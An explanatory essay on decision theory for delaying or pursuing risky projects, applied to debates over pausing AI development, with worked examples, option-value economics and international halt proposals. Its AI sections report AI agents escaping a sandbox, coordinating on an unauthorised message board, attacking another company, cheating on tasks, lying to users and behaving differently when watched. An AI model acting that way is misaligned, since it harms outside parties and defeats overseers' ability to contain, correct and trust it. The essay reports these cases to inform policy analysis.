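# Waiting to study a dangerous project, or going ahead: the value of information and the cost of delay

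## The choice between waiting and going ahead

Some projects could cause an irreversible disaster. More study might make such a project safer, but in the meantime people die of other causes, other dangers build up, and rivals may go ahead. When to wait is an old problem in environmental economics and decision theory, and since 2023 it has also become a central dispute in the politics of artificial intelligence (AI).

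An invented example contains most of the problem. A dam has a crack, and engineers know how to repair it, but the work strains the wall and has a 10% chance of breaking the dam. A year of study would cut that chance to 4%, and a second year would cut it to 3%. Meanwhile the crack stays open, and each year there is a 3% chance that a flood breaks the dam before the engineers have touched it. A successful repair makes the dam safe for good. The dam survives only if no flood comes first and the repair then works, so the two chances multiply:

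| Repair begins | No flood breaks the dam first | The repair works | The dam survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| After one year | 97% | 96% | 93.1% |
| After two years | 94.1% | 97% | 91.3% |

One year of study is best. Out of a thousand such dams, immediate repair would destroy 100. If the repairs waited a year, floods would destroy 30 dams and the repairs about 39 more, for a total of 69. If they waited two years, floods would destroy 59 and the repairs 28, for a total of 87.

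The launch risk is the chance that the project itself causes a catastrophe when it goes ahead, here the 10%, 4% or 3% chance that the repair breaks the wall. The background risk is the chance per year of death or disaster from other causes while the project waits, here the 3% chance of a flood. The engineers face the launch risk once, whenever they start, and the background risk every year until then.

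Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as another year of study removes more danger than it adds. The first year takes six percentage points off the launch risk and adds about three points of flood risk. The second takes off only one point and again adds about three, so the engineers should start work after the first year. If the chance of a flood were above 6.25% a year, they should repair at once. If it were below about 1% a year, the second year of study would also be worthwhile.

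A high launch risk alone is therefore no reason to wait. Suppose the repair had a 40% chance of breaking the dam and no amount of study could lower it. Waiting would then gain nothing, and the choice would be between repairing the dam now and never repairing it. Without the repair, the dam has a 74% chance of lasting ten years, which is better than the 60% chance that the repair works, but a slightly less than 50% chance of lasting 23 years. The better choice depends on how far ahead the people living below the dam want to plan.

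The rule also covers only the year ahead, so it can mislead when the benefits of study come late. If three years of research produced nothing until the end and then removed the launch risk completely, each of the first two years would look like a waste. Yet waiting all three years would give the dam a 91.3% chance, compared with 90% for repairing now.

### Steps that nobody can take back

A step is irreversible when nobody can undo it after learning its results. For example, if a repair breaks a dam's wall, the engineers cannot undo the damage and try a gentler method.

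In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis can never spend that afternoon working, and if a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. Losses from delay are irreversible in this sense too, so calling a harm irreversible is not enough to favour waiting.

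Sunstein finds two more useful meanings of "irreversible". One comes from environmental economics. Some steps prevent people from acting on what they learn later, and it can be worth paying to keep that flexibility. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". The other meaning comes from environmental ethics and concerns losses, such as the extinction of a species, that differ in kind from anything that might make up for them. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses.

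Irreversibility alone does not justify waiting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that the usual decision rule needs changing when irreversibility is combined with uncertainty and a chance to learn more. If the engineers could learn nothing from a year of study, being unable to rebuild the dam would give them no reason to wait. The OECD also notes that both costs and benefits can be irreversible. This is true of the dam, since neither a flood nor a botched repair could be undone.

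Waiting is not always the cautious choice. In the climate change debate, as Sunstein describes it, people who worry about irreversible harm want to "act, then learn". They would cut emissions now, because some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, while their opponents would rather study the matter first. With a dangerous new technology, by contrast, the people who fear irreversible harm are usually the ones asking for more time, because going ahead may close off later choices.

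### Why AI is the main modern case

AI has become the main modern case because a great deal may be at stake on both sides. Several companies are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Methods for alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend, remain imperfect, and a superintelligence with the wrong aims might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. The launch risk therefore includes the death of everyone. The background risk is also large. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a well-aligned superintelligence might help to prevent. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill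 the patient. Waiting carries a small daily risk of death that adds up, but a more skilful surgeon may be available next year.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, has made the matter urgent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May, and that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably finish alone was doubling about every four months. It also reports that no system could yet design and build its own successor without people. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement had started across the industry and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. If so, the time available for study is shrinking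 while the systems to be studied keep changing, which never happened at the dam. Another difference is that the dam's repair starts on a particular day, whereas Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may come through a long run of advances and deployments, with no single moment of launch. Bostrom's calculations still assume a single launch, because that makes the trade-off easier to see.

### Four things called a pause

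Much of the argument about AI goes wrong because people use one word for several proposals and also give a single event several names. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back some of its own work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026) called this a slowdown in the title of his report, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and wrote in the report that the company had paused its frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, used the word "pacing". These terms could describe three different policies, but here they all referred to the same one. It helps to distinguish four things.

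A halt is a stop to development that has no fixed end date or ends only when a stated condition holds. At the dam, it would mean no repair until the inspectors agree that the method is safe. The best-known example for AI is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the signatories want a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The wording in the press varies too. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) uses "halt" in the headline and "pause" in the opening lines. One signatory,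 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions can be right, because the length of a conditional halt depends on how hard the condition is to meet, which nobody knows at the start.

In a pause of fixed length, engineers study for a set time, such as a year, and then begin, whatever they have learned. An open letter in 2023 sought a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. On 30 November 2026, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's delay to its next training run was a matter of weeks. Planners can estimate the cost of such a pause in advance, but the pause may end before the engineers have learned enough.

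Developers can also build a system and then hold it back. Bostrom treats how long to spend building the system and how long to wait before rolling it out at scale as separate choices. The engineers at the dam might build a new steel gate at full speed, then spend months testing it on the bank before fitting it. During such a delay, researchers can examine the real system rather than only its weaker predecessors. But the dangerous system now exists, and its makers may be tempted to use it privately or release it early.

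Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping it, as the engineers might repair one stretch of wall at a time and inspect each before starting the next. Amodei says it means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this, without halting training or technical progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but still argues that the industry must slow down. Some supporters of pacing want the tools for it to be ready first. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which requests US government support for an international effort to develop the tools that deliberate pacing would need. The signatories wanted "the option to buy time", but did not yet ask anyone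 to slow down.

Someone can consistently support one kind of pause and oppose another, as Amodei does, so an argument against a halt with no end date may not apply to a three-month delay to a release. Any credible pause also needs terms, which *When AI builds itself* lists as what triggers the pause, what lifts it, and who decides whether either has happened.

### Where the disagreement lies

The dam engineers had an easy decision because they knew every number and nobody else could alter the wall. With AI, people dispute the numbers and nobody controls the whole project, so whether to wait depends on the answers to three questions.

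For the dam, the loss from waiting was 3% a year. For AI, it depends partly on facts, such as the chance of a war or an engineered pandemic, and partly on whose losses count. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Someone who gives most weight to those deaths will estimate a much larger loss than someone who considers only dangers that could end civilisation, even if they agree on every fact.

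The choice depends on how much safer waiting makes the project. The case for studying the dam for a year rested only on the drop in risk from 10% to 4%, and the case against a second year rested on the much smaller drop to 3%. Nobody has comparable estimates of how much each year of study would reduce the risk from AI. Amodei asks what developers would do with the extra time, and the answer may depend on what kind of system they have to study and how soon the useful discoveries run out.

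The case for waiting depends on whether others will wait too and whether the delay will end. Suppose a careless crew also wants to repair the dam, by a method with a 20% chance of breaking it, and there is a one in four chance that this crew starts work just before the year of study is over. The dam's chance of surviving a one-year wait then falls from 93.1% to 89.2%, and the careful engineers would do better to start now. *When AI builds itself* raises the same worry about AI, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up. A delay can also go on too long. If the engineers kept studying for ten years while the launch risk stayed at 3%, the dam's chance of survival would drop to 71.5%, far below what it would have been if they had started on the first day.

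## The case for finding out first

At the dam, a year of study made the repair safer. Study can also be useful without making anything safer, because it can help people decide whether to go ahead. A survey of the rock under a dam doesn't strengthen the wall, but the owners may cancel the repair after reading it. This simpler use is a good place to begin because its value is easy to calculate.

### What a test is worth

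The value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before deciding, compared with deciding now. To calculate it, find the best choice after each possible result of the study, and average the payoffs of those choices, weighting each result by its probability. Then subtract the expected payoff of the best choice available today:

value of information = Σ P(result) × (best expected payoff given that result) − (best expected payoff without a result)

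For someone deciding alone, the answer is never below zero, because that person can always ignore what the study found.

Suppose a project gains 1 if it is safe and loses 5 if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is safe is 90%. Refusing the project gives 0. Going ahead without testing has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so owners who had to decide today would go ahead. With a perfect test, they would launch the project in the 90% of cases where it is safe and cancel it in the rest, which has an expected value of 0.9. The test therefore adds 0.5, and the owners should take it as long as they would lose less than that by running it and waiting for the result.

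Real tests miss some dangerous projects. Suppose a test catches 80% of them and never flags a safe one. Out of a thousand such projects, the 900 safe ones pass, 80 of the dangerous ones fail, and the other 20 dangerous ones pass. The average payoff is (900 − 20 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.8, so the owners still get most of what a perfect test would give them. The test would be useful even if it also flagged some safe projects, and the owners would do better to ignore its warnings only if it flagged more than 44% of them.

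If the possible loss is 100, going ahead without a test is worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so the owners refuse and get 0. A perfect test still adds 0.9, but the 80% test adds nothing. Of the 920 projects that pass it, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.2%, and at these stakes a launch makes sense only if the chance of danger is below about 1%. The owners would therefore refuse even after a pass. The test has to catch more than 91% of dangerous projects to change the decision. At exactly 91%, nine dangerous projects pass out of every 1,000 tested, and the 900 they lose cancels the 900 gained from the safe projects.

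| Test | Expected payoff if the loss is 5 | Expected payoff if the loss is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0 (refuse) |
| Catches 80% of dangerous projects | 0.8 | 0 (refuse even after a pass) |
| Catches 95% | 0.875 | 0.4 |
| Perfect | 0.9 | 0.9 |

As the possible disaster gets worse, a perfect answer becomes more valuable, but a rough answer may become useless. People who want study before a step that could end civilisation therefore need to ask how reliable the study will be. A mediocre test gives a developer no grounds for taking such a step.

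### Keeping the choice open

A test helps only if the choice is still open when the result arrives. Two 1974 papers worked out the value of keeping a choice open. One of them, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), considered a piece of wilderness that nobody could restore once it was developed. If people will learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. Environmental economists call this quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea that depended on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value exists even for a planner who does not mind risk.

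*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examines a real case, a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proves that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

A hypothetical road shows why. It would bring benefits of 4, after all costs, in each of two decades. The forest in its path is worth 3 in the first decade and, with equal chances, either 1 or 8 in the second. The planners will know which by the time the second decade begins. Building now gives 8, which is more than the average of 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 from keeping the forest for both decades. The planners can do better than either by waiting ten years, then building if the forest turns out to be worth 1 and keeping it if it turns out to be worth 8. That gives an average of 3 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 8 = 9.

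The option value here is 1.5, the difference in value between keeping the forest with a chance to reconsider and keeping it whatever happens. The value of information is only 1, because planners who could not learn more would have built the road and received 8. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that the two quantities are related but distinct, though many people treat them as the same.

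Business investment has the same structure. According to Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, most investments can be delayed, but a firm cannot get its money back once it has made them. A firm with a project it could start at any time therefore holds something like a financial option, the right, but not the duty, to buy an asset at a set price. Starting the project uses up the option, so the project has to earn enough to cover both its cost and the value of the lost option. Dixit and Pindyck developed this idea into a general theory of investment in a 1994 book. The option value in their theory arises from the familiar combination of irreversibility, uncertainty and a chance to learn by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compared it with the option value in the wilderness papers.

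Ben Bernanke, who later headed the US central bank, had already used such reasoning to explain why investment rises and falls over the business cycle. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983), firms weigh the extra returns from committing early against the information they gain by waiting. A working paper of the same title (Bernanke, 1980) states that a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that the next period will reveal the investment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. For the invented road, a decade's delay costs 1, since the road would have brought 4 and the forest brings 3. There is a one in two chance of regretting the road, and the regret would be 8 − 4 = 4. The expected regret is therefore 2, which is more than the cost of delay, so the planners should wait.

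The rule does not include good news. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, calls this the "bad news principle" and traces the name to the 1983 article. Maoz explains that an investor who waits for good news and then invests earns the same profits from that day on as one who invested at the start, so only what happens in the meantime can make a difference between them. The same is true of the road. Suppose that whenever the forest turns out to be worth little, the road is worth 40 in the second decade rather than 4. Building now then gives 26 and waiting gives 27, so waiting is still better by exactly 1. If the bad news is worse, and the forest may turn out to be worth 12 rather than 8, waiting is better by 3.

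Larger stakes can even make waiting more attractive. In one of Bernanke's examples, firms do not know whether an energy cartel will last. They can buy energy-intensive machines, which pay very well if the cartel collapses and badly if it survives, or energy-saving machines, which pay moderately either way. Either machine would earn something and idle money earns nothing, yet the firms may do best to buy neither until the cartel's future is clearer. If the best payoff rose a thousandfold, the moderate one a hundredfold and the worst one tenfold, investment today would probably fall to zero, because buying the wrong machine would cost far more.

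For AI, the principle means that the size of the benefit is not by itself a reason to hurry. A cure for ageing that arrives in 2040 is just as good from then on whether or not someone took a risk to try to get it sooner. But the principle holds the cost of delay fixed, and a larger benefit often raises that cost. People who die before 2040 never receive the cure, and a war before then might mean that nobody does.

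### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that expecting to learn more later is a reason to be more careful now for some choices but not for others.

When a choice is all-or-nothing and irreversible, the prospect of better information strengthens the case for waiting. Better forecasts about the forest raise the value of waiting, but they don't help planners who have already built the road. So if waiting was the better choice with poor forecasts, it is still the better choice with good ones. Epstein gets the same result for a planner who can pave part of a stretch of farmland now and more of it later. The better the information the planner expects, the less land the planner should pave today.

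Saving money is different. Epstein imagines a person who spreads a fixed sum over three periods. Money spent in the first period is gone, so spending is irreversible too. Before the second period, the person will get news about how well an investment will pay. Expecting more informative news is a reason to save more now, to have money ready if the news is good. It is also a reason to spend more now, because better decisions later will make the future more comfortable. Which reason is stronger depends on the person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly someone dislikes gambling with a given share of their wealth. In Epstein's model, expecting more informative news leads to more saving if the measure is below 1, less if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1.

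Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a useful substance that may turn out to be toxic and that builds up over time, as greenhouse gases do. If relative risk aversion is constant and there is no limit on how far people can cut back later, the prospect of better science justifies using less of the substance now only if relative risk aversion is below 1. Estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100. In a simulation with a value of 0.5, moving from no expected learning to the most they tried cut the best level of use today from 10 to 4, and to below 2 when nobody could remove what had built up. With a value of 2, expected learning raised the best level of use when the build-up could be removed. When it couldn't, expected learning raised the best level over some ranges and lowered it over others.

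Later work found that irreversibility is a somewhat better guide than Epstein's theorem had suggested. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, irreversibility favours caution in more kinds of problem than economists had recognised, but it may not do so when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

For AI, whether the prospect of learning more favors waiting depends on the choice being made. Switching on a superintelligence that nobody could switch off would be an all-or-nothing choice, so the prospect of learning more can only strengthen the case for waiting. But how fast to build more capable systems is a matter of degree. A government might reasonably accept somewhat faster development today if it expects great progress in alignment research, because it expects better methods to be ready when the dangerous systems arrive.

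### Spreading a technology slowly while its harms come to light

Society can also adopt a technology gradually and watch what happens. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this choice with generative AI in mind. In their economic model, each sector can use an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back.

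Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there is one to come. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the disaster exists and assume that, if it does, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch once

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × loss

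where μ is the current probability that the disaster exists, λ is the chance per year that an existing disaster strikes, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the loss is everything the sector would then forgo and suffer, in present value. This is Bernanke's rule again, with the benefit of moving now on one side and the expected regret on the other.

The best path for adopting the new technology is slow at first and speeds up later. In a numerical example, half of the sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8% a year.

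Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives the surprising result that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. They assume that the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and they discount the future at 4% a year. For a sector whose damage would be three times its output, getting stuck with the technology after a disaster at the start would cost about 193 times the sector's current yearly output at the lower growth rate, and about 1,050 times at the higher rate. The second figure is much larger because damage that grows at nearly the discount rate hardly shrinks when discounted. The benefits hardly shrink either, so a short delay gives up little of their total value. If the damage would be smaller than the sector's output, the result reverses, and a faster-improving technology should spread faster.

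Without regulation, firms switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order if the most harmful uses are the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxing the technology's use and barring it from the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record of safe use.

The model is a weaker argument for halting AI research than it may appear, because it concerns how a technology spreads through the economy and takes the technology's improvement as given. It also assumes that people learn about the harms equally fast however few sectors use the technology, although a chatbot's effect on schoolchildren may be hard to discover unless schools use it. The economist Joshua Gans concludes instead that in many scenarios, rules that apply after harm has appeared, especially legal liability, work better than restrictions in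 advance. This is plausible if courts still function after the harm and the company responsible can pay, but such rules don't help against a disaster after which neither is true.

### Astronomical waste

The most far-reaching argument for putting safety before speed begins with an enormous cost of delay. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, points out that stars are burning unused, and that an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support an immense number of happy lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷, the computers could run roughly 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay in settling the region would then lose about 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a computer could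 house a person, counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, still gives a loss of more than ten trillion possible lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that someone who wants to maximise the expected number of good lives should care about whether humanity reaches the stars and hardly at all about when. This is despite losses from delay that look like an overwhelming reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. If the resources will last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of their value, whereas extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth about 1% of a billion years, which is how Bostrom gets his figure of more than 10 million years of delay.

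The conclusion depends on the ethical premises that a good life counts just as much however many others there are, that future lives would be worth living, that it is good to bring extra happy people into existence, and that a life matters as much in a million years as it does now. The last premise greatly affects how long a delay can be justified. If a planner discounts the future by 1% a year, each year of delay loses about 1% of its value, so a one-point cut in risk would justify waiting about one year rather than ten million.

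The argument also depends on a factual premise, that waiting lowers the total risk of extinction. As at the dam, the background risk counts against waiting. If it were one in 10,000 a year, a century of delay would cancel the whole one-percentage-point gain.

Someone with a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, should reason differently. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. That would be a terrible loss, but roughly as large as other great evils such as poverty and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come first. If people alive today might also live long enough to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, speed matters a great deal, because they have to survive until it arrives. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in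 a catastrophe, as Bostrom did for superintelligence in 2026.

### Three objections

Some knowledge comes only from building. Engineers learned how aircraft fail by flying them, and thinking alone may never reveal what a new kind of AI system will do. Bernanke accepted that learning by doing could be a reason to invest early, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that it might justify trying a new technology in a few sectors first. This is a good objection to waiting and only thinking, but a small trial is also a way of finding out first. Suppose that, for the project with a possible loss of 100, a trial identifies every dangerous version but sets off the disaster itself in one dangerous case out of twenty. The trial is then worth 0.4, the same as a test that catches 95% of dangerous versions. If it sets off the disaster in more than 9% of dangerous cases, it is not worth running. A useful trial therefore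 has to be much safer than the full project but similar enough to it that people can learn from the result.

Sunstein is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, the rule that calls for protective measures before the evidence of harm is complete. He argues that in its strong form the principle forbids every option, because every option carries risks. For example, a rule against taking risks would forbid a regulator both from keeping a new drug off the market until it is proven safe, since patients may die of the disease, and from allowing it, since others may die of side effects. Precautions can also be hard to reverse. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's work on pollution controls: a country that builds them and then learns that the pollution was harmless cannot get its money back at once. In AI policy, *Radical Optionality* describes a similar problem for governments,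 which may lock in bad rules if they act too early and lose the chance to act if they wait too long.

The objection succeeds against the strong form of the precautionary principle. The version that governments adopted at Rio in 1992 is milder and says only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Gollier and colleagues call the principle "devoid of practical content". The argument from the value of information does not depend on either version. It favours waiting only when the expected losses from acting too soon are larger than those from waiting, so anyone who uses it has to estimate the losses from waiting.

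Finally, a study has no value if it cannot change the decision. In Epstein's farmland example, a planner who would make the same choice after either of two reports gains nothing from telling them apart. Similarly, a company that would launch its system whatever the tests showed gains nothing from testing, however good the tests are.

It is easy to give up on study too soon by judging each test separately. With a possible loss of 100, one test that catches 80% of dangerous projects is worth nothing, so an owner who considered two such tests one at a time would refuse both. But if the tests fail independently, they catch 96% between them and are together worth 0.5. If both miss the same 20% of dangerous projects, perhaps because both rely on a system behaving the same way whether or not people are watching, the second test adds nothing to the first.

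## The case for halting AI development now

People who want to stop AI development think it resembles the project with a possible loss of 100. In their view, the stakes are so high and the tests so unreliable that developers should refuse to go ahead even after a system passes. Their proposals differ in what would stop and for how long, but most assume that the launch risk is high, that nobody could correct a mistake afterwards, that AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's understanding of them, and that no present method can show that a system is safe.

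### The four premises

All four appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10% chance of future AI causing human extinction. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, once AI can outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%.

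These figures are opinions that nobody can check against past cases, but the argument does not need a precise estimate. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. By that standard, even a 1% chance of extinction would be far too high.

Most technologies became safer because people survived the early failures and learned from them. Scher and colleagues doubt that this will work for superintelligence. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Researchers can safely experiment on weaker systems, but what they learn may not apply to stronger ones.

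Developers make AI models through an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, and sometimes trillions, rather than by writing the model's behaviour line by line. Afterwards, nobody can say with confidence why the model made a particular choice or how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. The time left to find out may be short. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought it slightly less likely than not that AI would be able to take over AI research completely in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived that soon.

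Scher and colleagues cite failures at easier tasks as evidence that nobody can show a system to be safe. Users can still "jailbreak" leading models, or get round their safeguards with carefully written prompts, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to stop them. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) describes a larger failure that followed in July 2026. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, found an unauthorised message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages in a week. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on the AI software company Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the breakout to its models' repeated cheating on tasks.

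Such failures are good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably get the behaviour they want. They are weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to overthrow humanity, since a model that cheats on a coding task may have no aim beyond finishing it. But the premise is only that nobody can show a system to be safe, and some researchers who are more hopeful about alignment accept it too. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but says in an interview summarised by Reed (2026) that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working once AI surpasses human level.

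### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

The first proposal to attract wide attention was much milder than these premises might suggest. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not arrange the pause quickly.

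The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. They also wanted policymakers to set up regulators, track large stocks of computing power and make companies liable for harm. The rest of the industry could carry on, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers did not want to ban all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. The letter listed precedents such as human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

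The letter's safety rules had to meet a very demanding standard, making systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but the letter gave no reason to think that six months would be enough to develop them, and it did not specify what should happen if they were not ready by then. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed when Fortune (2023) reported the letter's release. The total later passed 31,000, but none of the leading developers stopped training.

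Later proposals dropped the fixed period. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have both led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the starkest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Scher and colleagues quote it, their thesis is that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding, would lead to human extinction. On this view, people might one day build it safely with methods that do not yet exist, but even the most careful company would fail with today's methods, so it makes no difference who builds it first. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide stop that lasts until the science has changed. By their reasoning, a six-month pause would do little unless it were extended.

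The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 also asked for a stop with no time limit, until scientists and the public were satisfied, but it did not claim that doom was certain. Its supporters include people who agree on little else. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the first signatories. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 134,000 people have now signed.

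Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The poll shows the idea is popular, but not how much people would give up for it.

The statement also does not specify when a company that makes each model a little more capable than the last would begin to violate a ban on developing superintelligence. The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, so every company knew whether it had exceeded that limit.

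### What a worldwide stop would involve

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to show what the prohibition in the statement could look like in practice. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The newer draft is much more detailed. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country, and either could veto the coalition's decisions.

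Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the computation used in training, which inspectors can measure. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
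| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that already exists | Banned |

The main limit is slightly below the level of strong models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are widely used AI chips, and move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner who stayed within this cluster limit could train small models freely but could not practically train a forbidden one.

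The most controversial provision restricts research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but they think this one is necessary because better methods would gradually make a limit on computation ineffective. The computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. After two more years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as a run nine times as large does today. A single discovery can have a similar effect. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

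The stop might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it when alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. A single, internationally monitored project might then cautiously develop more capable AI. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is. This is an argument from option value, since leaders could end a long halt early if the research went well. The argument depends on leaders being willing to do so, and Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology.

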